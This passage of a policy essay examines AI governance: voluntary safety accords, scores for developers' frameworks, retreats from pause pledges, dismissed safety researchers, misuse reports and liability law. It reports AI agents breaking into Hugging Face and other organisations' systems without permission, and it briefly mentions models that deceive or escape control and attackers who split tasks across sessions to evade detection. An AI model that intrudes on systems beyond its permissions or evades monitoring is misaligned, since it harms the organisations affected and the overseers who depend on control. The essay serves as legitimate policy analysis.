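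Arithmetic supports Weil's objection to the cap. Under strict liability, the $2 billion precaution saved the developer with $300 billion only $1.5 billion in expected liability. Capping its liability at $16 billion would cut that saving to $80 million.

But the objection does not apply to Trout's plan in the same way, because the developer would pay for the whole risk in advance. If the government could estimate the risk well, the fee would give a stronger incentive than Weil's uncapped liability, under which a developer can lose no more than it owns. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can price the risk beforehand.

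Weil's account of nuclear safety also raises a problem for using liability as the main tool. Weil notes that nuclear plants are much safer than coal or gas plants, and about as safe as wind and solar power. They achieved this under strict regulation and a low cap on liability, so regulation is probably the main reason for their safety. Weil adds that the rules have almost entirely stifled the industry since Congress strengthened them in 1974. High building costs and slow growth in demand for electricity also contributed, but Weil's concern about strict rules is fair. Rules that hold back a safe source of power can lead to deaths if people burn coal instead, and overly strict AI rules could similarly delay useful medicines.

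Trout does not expect insurance to replace regulation either, but hopes that insurers and government experts will learn to model the risks, which would make it easier to write good rules later. That happened with nuclear power partly because reactors have many minor faults that engineers can study. It would work for AI only if people can learn about large failures by studying small ones.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

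After Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American reactors realised that a serious accident at any one reactor could close them all. Within months they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, so a poor rating embarrasses them in front of their peers. It can also raise the plant's insurance premiums.

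This system goes much further than the early version of Responsible Care. The inspectors know what a well-run control room looks like, can enter the plant and have some means of penalising a bad operator. But peer pressure sometimes failed without government help. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before 1987, when federal regulators shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board for changes, and senior managers left.

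AI shares some of the nuclear industry's advantages for self-regulation, since there are few leading developers and a disaster caused by one would probably bring restrictions on all. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas most American electricity companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran their reactors. An AI institute, like Friedman's plan, would therefore need inspectors who did not work for a rival.

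AI inspectors would also have fewer established practices to check against. A nuclear inspector can tell an operator to follow a procedure that has worked elsewhere for decades, but no AI developer has a proven method for making a highly capable model safe. Inspectors could begin with simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether anyone could delay a launch because of the results, and how well the company protects its models from theft. As at Peach Bottom, a company that did badly would have more reason to listen to inspectors if a regulator could stop it from operating.

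## What AI companies and their employees have done under voluntary commitments

Nuclear operators accept peer inspection partly because a regulator can close their plants. AI companies have made most of their safety promises without such pressure. The latest is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the White House accord of September 29, 2026. President Trump signed it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

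### The accord of September 2026

The accord, which The Tribune quotes, has four layers. First, companies must monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes any problems.

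The White House announced no means of enforcing these promises, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditors find, or sets a level of danger at which the company must stop training a model.

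The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, sees the accord as a flexible way to find faults before they hurt anyone. Companies can change their controls as models change, and can hire an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. After an accident, the audits could help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. The institute also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks its public commitments.

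The FTC could most easily act against a plain falsehood, such as a company claiming to have an outside auditor when it has none. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, since the accord does not define the word. A company that openly withdrew from the accord might not be deceiving anyone. Senator Blumenthal raised a similar objection, that companies could simply stop being morally bound. At the same hearing, Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, called for outside input so that the companies' promises would not be "just empty declarations", as Roll Call reported. The companies could partly answer both senators by promising six months' notice before withdrawing or weakening a commitment.

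The Cato Institute argues that a new company that never signed the accord would have no obligations under it, unless courts came to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care. It also argues that because nobody has defined the penalties, officials could impose anything from a fine to export controls that keep a model off the market. They could therefore punish a company too lightly or too harshly depending on whether the government likes it.

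### Scores for earlier promises

In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight promises from AI companies, such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in 16 companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, which signed last, lowest at 13%.

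Companies did well where keeping a promise also helped them sell their products. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power. Eleven provided no evidence that they protected model weights. Members of Responsible Care similarly seem to have been better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution.

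A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, since the company may have had good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A high score can also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them passed automatically because they made neither. The scores also cannot show whether companies acted because of their promises or would have done the same anyway.

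At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and how they will respond. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to set limits on risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay within them. Eight of the twenty had still not published a framework.

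*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that had been published. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it could hardly be better. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for Anthropic's framework. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

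The AI industry is newer than nuclear power, but lack of knowledge explains only part of its shortfall, because a company that copied the best existing framework on every point would score 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could borrow established methods from other industries. Seven of the 12 frameworks provided for no internal audit of AI risk, and only Anthropic's described in detail an executive responsible for that risk.

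The accord would fill some of these gaps if companies kept to it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, for example, had not committed to independent audits in their frameworks. But the four layers leave out the strongest part of the Seoul promise, which was to stop if a model was too dangerous.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. No company got higher than a D+ on preparing for AI that might escape human control.

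Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which received a failing grade, complained that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The reviewers may well grade strictly, but that would affect the grades more than the ranking, and all three assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two.

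| Company | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 promises | Strength of safety framework (2025) | Overall safety grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI scored 83% in one assessment and 33% in another because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step towards a vague promise, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared written policies with good practice in mature industries. Neither team could check what happened inside the company. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without the document in which companies usually report them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders check whether companies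 follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had already agreed to such reviews, though Anthropic's covered only whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

None of these scores measures how likely a company is to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI received the best grade for risk assessment in July 2026, the same month its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, which came first overall, has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Careful companies may find and report more incidents than careless ones, so counting incidents is not a reliable way to compare companies.

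The absence of a catastrophe so far also can't show whether voluntary commitments keep the risk low. If five companies each ran a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe per year, the chance of three years without one would still be 86% (0.99^15). If each ran a risk of only 0.01%, it would be 99.9%. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore almost as likely with dangerous companies as with safe ones.

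### Promises that companies changed

There is more evidence of how companies behave when a promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's first framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, set out which safeguards the company needed before its models could become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus.

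In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if competitors did not. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would have done little good if less careful rivals had carried on. But it made the promise for this kind of situation, since a company without competitors would lose little by pausing. Its explanation is also a strong argument against relying on voluntary promises, because it comes from the company with the best safety ratings.

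The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind now say they would support a pause if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped. None has offered to pause first, and they have not defined what would start or end such a pause.

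Anthropic at least explained its decision at length. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened their frameworks without clear reasons. One of Google DeepMind's limits applied to AI that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate, but the company later removed the figure. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the limits on hacking ability in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, omitted those limits. Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a rule written years earlier, but unless they explain the change, outsiders can't tell whether they are fixing a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

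Some frameworks also let companies relax their standards if their competitors are less careful. The newer version of Google DeepMind's framework allows it to justify releasing a model because the model adds little to the risk competitors already pose. This is reasonable in a single case, because withholding a model protects few people if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. But if companies do this many times, the whole industry could become steadily more dangerous. If Alder and Birch, the two companies in the earlier race, took turns accepting 10% more risk than the other, each might feel that it had added little. After ten turns, the risk would be 2.6 times as high as at the start.

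OpenAI has recently become stricter. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it said it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It was also rewriting its safety framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, rated Astra as the company's first model to reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which required stronger safeguards.

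These measures were expensive, and OpenAI took them while competing hard with rivals, so competition does not always stop companies from being cautious. But OpenAI acted after an embarrassing public failure. Duball reports that The New York Times found that employees had raised security concerns months earlier and that the company had ignored them. There is also some doubt about how far OpenAI's priorities have changed. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that prepared for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

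The companies seem most willing to make sacrifices after an incident in which carelessness has hurt them, and least willing when they would have to hold back alone to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. This gives some protection against dangers that begin with small failures, but much less against a catastrophe that comes without warning.

### Employees who object

Employees can often see whether a company keeps its promises long before outsiders can. In 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left OpenAI. One was Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo,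 who worked on governance, left after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, and gave up shares in the company to be free to criticise it. More employees resigned from AI companies in September and October 2026.

In 2024, OpenAI also fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two of the eight who left that year, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

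At about the time it signed the White House accord, OpenAI fired three more employees, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told Korbak that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and believes OpenAI really fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking any secrets.

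In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three fired researchers said they had coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email. They worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators.

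In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that these went beyond what the letter describes. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

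Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company whose models can find unknown security flaws has good reason to control information about them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, since those employees don't know what the three did wrong. That matters for the accord because an outside auditor will learn little from employees who are afraid to speak.

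### Whether to stay or leave

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Leaving deprives a company of scarce skills and makes it harder for the company to cite respected researchers as evidence that it is careful. It can also give people more freedom to speak. Kokotajlo testified at the Senate hearing in September 2026.

The case for staying is that some work can be done only from inside the company. METR's investigation, which revealed the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, depended on the cooperation of someone who understood OpenAI's systems. If Korbak had resigned a year earlier, a replacement might have been less helpful.

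What an employee does matters as much as whether someone else would take the job. An engineer who makes models more powerful may slow the company down by leaving, while a safety researcher who leaves may make the company more dangerous. If a safety researcher's work cuts a company's yearly risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people from 1% to 0.99%, it saves 100 lives a year on average. But if the researcher's reputation also helps the company raise money and release models sooner, and this adds more than 0.01 percentage points to the risk, leaving would be better.

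Nobody can measure these effects precisely, and people with large salaries and valuable shares have an obvious incentive to believe they do more good by staying. Employees could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them resign, such as a launch despite a failed safety test, and telling a few colleagues. Leike's experience suggests that it may also be time to leave when the company no longer provides the resources the work needs.

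Employees have much more power when they act together, though they may not use it for safety. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring him back, and he soon returned. The accord relies on independent directors to make sure companies fix their problems, but directors may be unable to enforce a decision that nearly all the staff oppose.

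### What whistleblower protection adds

Some employees would report a danger if they could do so without losing their jobs. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 framework offered staff a way to report violations anonymously and promised a policy to protect them from retaliation. Anthropic also promised not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but did not promise to protect people who used it, and most of the other companies promised little or nothing. A good policy may also fail in practice. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's policy reasonable marks for quality but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

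A company's promise not to retaliate is itself voluntary, and the managers who would have to keep it may be the ones an employee has reported. Legal protection can let someone outside the company decide whether its stated reason for firing an employee was genuine. But a law that protects only people who report crimes won't help an employee who reveals that the company broke a voluntary promise, if breaking it was legal.

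Protection for AI workers would therefore need to cover those who raise serious dangers as well as crimes, whether with the government or with approved evaluators. It could still limit what employees publish, since details of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. Under such a rule, the three researchers could have challenged their dismissals before an independent body, and OpenAI would have had to show that body its evidence.

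## How far user responsibility works against misuse

Even a company that kept all its safety promises would have some customers who want to do harm. Companies, police and courts already hold such people responsible in several ways, which work much better against ordinary crime than against attempted mass murder.

### How users answer for what they do

AI companies publish usage policies that forbid things like threats, weapons development and fraud. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company enforces its own. Automated systems look for possible violations, and trained staff review what the systems flag. If someone has broken a serious rule, OpenAI closes all their accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI tells the police only if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

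Terms of service can also shift risk to users. They may limit what the company owes a user, or require a business customer to cover claims that other people bring against the company. But a stranger who gets hurt never agreed to those terms and can still sue the company, and a customer's promise to cover such claims is worth little if the customer can't pay them.

Criminal law applies to AI users as it does to anyone else. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* describes a threat that Anthropic's safety systems flagged. A reviewer found it credible and told the police, and the woman now faces a felony charge. The Florida law covers only messages that another person may view, so a court may have to decide whether a chat with an AI model counts. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* reports that a student in Missouri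 asked ChatGPT whether he would go to jail for damaging 17 parked cars, and that investigators found the conversation on his phone and used it as evidence.

Governments increasingly ask for user data. OpenAI received 309 such requests in the second half of 2025, and the figures in its *Trust & transparency* add up to 794 for the first half of 2026.

Closing an account may achieve little if nobody outside the company knows why. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, for violating its usage policy. Staff reviewed the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. Eight months later, the same person killed eight people, most of them at a local school. OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) told the Canadian government that the killer had also used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the killer's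 name. She said OpenAI's newer rules would lead it to report the first account if it discovered that account today.

According to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026), AI companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI published no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

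### What misuse reports show

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the fullest account of who misuses AI. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected Russian spies, Chinese police, Iranian surveillance units, criminal gangs and one person working alone against European political parties.

Some of them did a lot of damage first. The lone attacker broke into at least 14 organisations and ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. A criminal group used one stolen key for about three weeks. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

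Anthropic often caught propaganda campaigns earlier, because the people running them use AI to plan and write material before publishing it. One French advertising company published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but few real readers seem to have engaged with them.

The usual penalty was a ban, sometimes with a tip to the authorities. A ban does little to stop a determined group. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries secret access to its models. The operators were back within days, and they used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse. Another user had built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so closing the user's Claude account did not shut it down. A refusal can have equally little effect.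 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT refused to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway.

These reports can't show how much misuse companies miss. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but included only those it knew enough about to study in detail. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts used AI to write malware. An increase in bans could mean misuse is growing or detection is improving.

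Companies also see only part of each operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes Russian operatives who mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create the propaganda itself.

User responsibility is also hard to apply when even the company reading the conversations can't tell whether a user means harm. This is a particular problem in biology, where the same experiment may help to make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the scientists in its five biology cases meant any harm, and it withheld their names.

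### The few who are not deterred

The case for blaming the user is strongest when the user does harm deliberately. RedState argues, for example, that the blame belongs to the hackers in China who impersonated Trump administration officials. That is right as a moral judgment, but an American court is unlikely to punish them. If the Chinese government protects or employs them, the threat of prison in the United States may not worry them at all.

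Other attackers expect to escape punishment by hiding. A stolen key makes their activity look like the key owner's, and a VPN hides their location. Punishment also does little to deter people who expect to die. DW reports that the Tumbler Ridge killer took her own life after the attack.

For common crimes, it may not matter much that some people cannot be deterred. If a million users were tempted to commit fraud and the fear of prison stopped 90% of them, 100,000 would still go ahead. They would do real harm, but society could survive it, and courts could order compensation for some of the victims.

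The same success rate is far too low when the crime is mass murder. Suppose an AI product has a billion users, and one in ten million wants to kill as many people as possible. That is 100 people, and deterring 90% of them leaves ten. If each of the ten independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). Without deterrence it would be 63.4%, so deterrence helps a great deal, but the remaining risk is still enormous.

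Making attacks harder would work even on people who don't fear punishment. If the developer's safeguards cut each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.01%, the total risk would be about 1% if punishment deterred nobody, and about 0.1% with deterrence as well. These figures are invented, and a real attacker's chance of success may be far lower, but they show why a very small number of attackers can matter more than the good behaviour of everyone else.

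It would also be hard to find the 100 attackers in advance. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 innocent users would flag a million of them. Even if it caught every attacker, only about one in 10,000 flagged users would be dangerous. Human reviewers could narrow the list, but they can make mistakes, as they did with the Tumbler Ridge account.

A developer can't do any of this monitoring once it has released a model for anyone to download. People can run their own copies, and the developer can't read their conversations, close their accounts or take the copies back. It can put a usage policy in the licence, but a contract is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder.

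### Guns, cars and shared blame

A user's guilt does not excuse a developer's carelessness, although developers may raise misuse as a defence in court. If a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar attacks a tenant, the burglar is guilty of the crime, but an American court may also hold the landlord liable for negligence. The tenant may then be able to recover money from the landlord that the burglar could not pay.

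Car law only partly supports the getaway-car argument. A carmaker is not liable for a robbery just because the robbers drove one of its cars. But since *Larsen v. General Motors* in 1968, American courts have generally expected carmakers to protect people in foreseeable crashes, even those caused by a driver's mistake. Carmakers can also face claims over crime. Several American cities sued Hyundai and Kia for selling cars without immobilisers, devices that make a car harder to steal, and a federal judge allowed the claims to proceed in 2023. Drivers have duties too, such as getting a licence and, in nearly every state, insurance.

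Gun companies have much stronger protection. Under a 2005 federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, victims generally can't sue a manufacturer or seller because a criminal misused a gun. The law makes exceptions for defective guns, for sellers who supply someone they should know is dangerous, and for companies that knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. Families of nine victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting sued the gunmaker Remington over its marketing, and its insurers agreed in 2022 to pay them $73 million.

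a16z proposes presuming that users are liable unless the developer was clearly at fault, which would move AI law closer to gun law. But a gunmaker can't watch how customers use a gun or switch it off after selling it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can do both, so it has less excuse for ignoring misuse. A developer that releases a model for download is more like a gunmaker, except that it chose to give up this control.

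### Dividing liability by who did the planning

AI agents make it harder to separate what the user did from what the product did. *Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) proposes dividing liability according to whether the human or the AI system planned the harmful step. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together through interlocking plans.

| Who did the planning | Example | Who would pay |
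|---|---|---|
| The human planned each step | Someone edits a document with ordinary software | Usually the user, unless the tool was defective or lacked a warning |
| The human set the goal and the AI chose the method | An agent agrees to an expensive contract while arranging meetings | The developer or deployer, if the agent could take big risks without asking |
| The AI made the plan and the human carried it out | A lawyer files a brief with court cases that a chatbot invented | Mainly the lawyer if the chatbot made its uncertainty clear, or the developer if it did not |
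| The AI pursued a goal that no human gave it | A companion chatbot starts to encourage self-harm | The developer |

The second row is based on the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He could not afford it and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. The client is usually not liable for the contractor's careless methods. Heyneman would share the liability if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited power to sign contracts.

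To decide such cases, a court would look at a log of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals. It would ask whether a human had set a goal, whether the harmful step was a means to that goal, whether the agent had permission for it, and whether the step was risky enough that the agent should have asked first. Yao would require developers or deployers to keep these logs, and courts could hold a missing log against them. This would give companies a good reason to make agents ask before they spend large sums or affect other people.

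The approach is less useful against deliberate attackers, whom Yao's examples do not cover. A user who tells an agent to steal a company's data should be liable even if the agent worked out how to do it. The contractor comparison is consistent with this, since Yao applies it to harmless requests, and a client who hires someone to commit a crime is also liable. It is less clear how much the developer should pay if the attacker got around reasonable safeguards.

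Attackers can also make the log misleading. If they use a stolen key, the log may identify the key's owner instead of them. Many of the people Anthropic caught had split their work into harmless-looking tasks across separate sessions. If the attacker runs a downloaded model, the developer has no log.

### What users can do together

Most users will never attack anyone, but as customers they can still put pressure on AI companies. The largest recent attempt is QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT that began in January 2026. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's leaders and to its government contracts. The campaign grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the American military hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing similar terms.

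On February 28, American users uninstalled the ChatGPT app at a rate 295% above normal, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* adds that downloads fell by 13%, Claude gained subscribers and the campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures.

People can react quickly, but a one-day jump in uninstalls does not show how many stayed away or how much revenue OpenAI lost. Even if all 2.5 million signatories had left, they would have been only 0.25% of a billion users. Some would have been using the free version, which costs OpenAI money to run. There is no good evidence that the boycott made OpenAI safer, though safety was not its main purpose.

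The historian Rutger Bregman argues that boycotts succeed when they concentrate on one vulnerable target. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* objects that his only example is the Montgomery bus boycott, and that he doesn't show it did much to end segregation. Targeting one AI company has a practical advantage, because customers can switch to a rival without giving up the technology. But if the rival is less careful, the boycott could make a catastrophe more likely.

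Customers also react more easily to a military contract than to weak safety tests, which they can't see. A boycott aimed at catastrophic risk would need a demand that outsiders could check, such as publishing the results of independent audits. Large business customers could make the same demand before renewing their contracts, and a company would notice losing one of them sooner than losing a few thousand free users.

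## What liability laws and bills say about large-scale AI harm

Business customers can refuse to renew their contracts with an AI company, but people who have no contract with the company and are harmed by its model must rely on the law. In early December 2026, the European Union was about to start applying a new liability law that covers AI. California already required the largest developers to publish safety plans, and New York and Illinois were about to do the same. Members of Congress had proposed several bills on who pays for harm from AI, but none had passed.

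### A claim under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

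Suppose the pharmacy chain in the earlier example operates in Germany. The customer who took ibuprofen with her blood thinner would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court would consider who was meant to use the chatbot, how they might foreseeably misuse it and whether it could learn new behaviour after its release. A notice that answers may be wrong would not protect the pharmacy from liability, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

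Most of the evidence would be in the companies' hands. If the customer presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the pharmacy to disclose what it has, such as test results, while protecting its trade secrets. Several presumptions also help her:

| If the customer shows that | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
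| The chatbot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The chatbot obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | A defect |
| The chatbot was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | The causal link |
| The case is too complex to prove even with the disclosed evidence, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever she has shown to be likely |

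The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence doesn't cover defects caused by software updates, or by missing safety updates, while the defendant still controls the product.

For advanced AI, the most important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might use it if a model turned out to have a hidden tendency to deceive people. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, so a published paper describing the problem could defeat the defence. Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to decide when behaviour was merely unexpected and when the underlying defect was undiscoverable. Member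 states can also drop this defence for certain kinds of product.

The pharmacy might instead argue that bad advice is information, which the directive does not count as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against a newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The customer's best answer is that she is suing over the software that produced the advice, whereas the newspaper case involved no software. That seems right, but no court has yet ruled on this argument under the new directive.

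The pharmacy and the AI developer could both be liable, the developer as the maker of a defective component. She could then collect the full amount from either. The directive sets no cap on damages, whereas the 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products with the same defect at €70 million.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a company could not use this law if an AI agent broke into its servers. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not count by themselves, and neither does damage to property used only for work. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects.

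### Why the EU withdrew a second directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with some of these cases. It would have kept each country's negligence law but made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI system did.

In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Critics had argued that the proposal overlapped with the product liability directive and the AI Act, and the Commission was also trying to reduce regulation. Companies and people with purely financial losses must now rely on the law of each member state, without the help the proposal would have given them.

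### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316 prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which contains the rule, defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can argue that someone else was more at fault.

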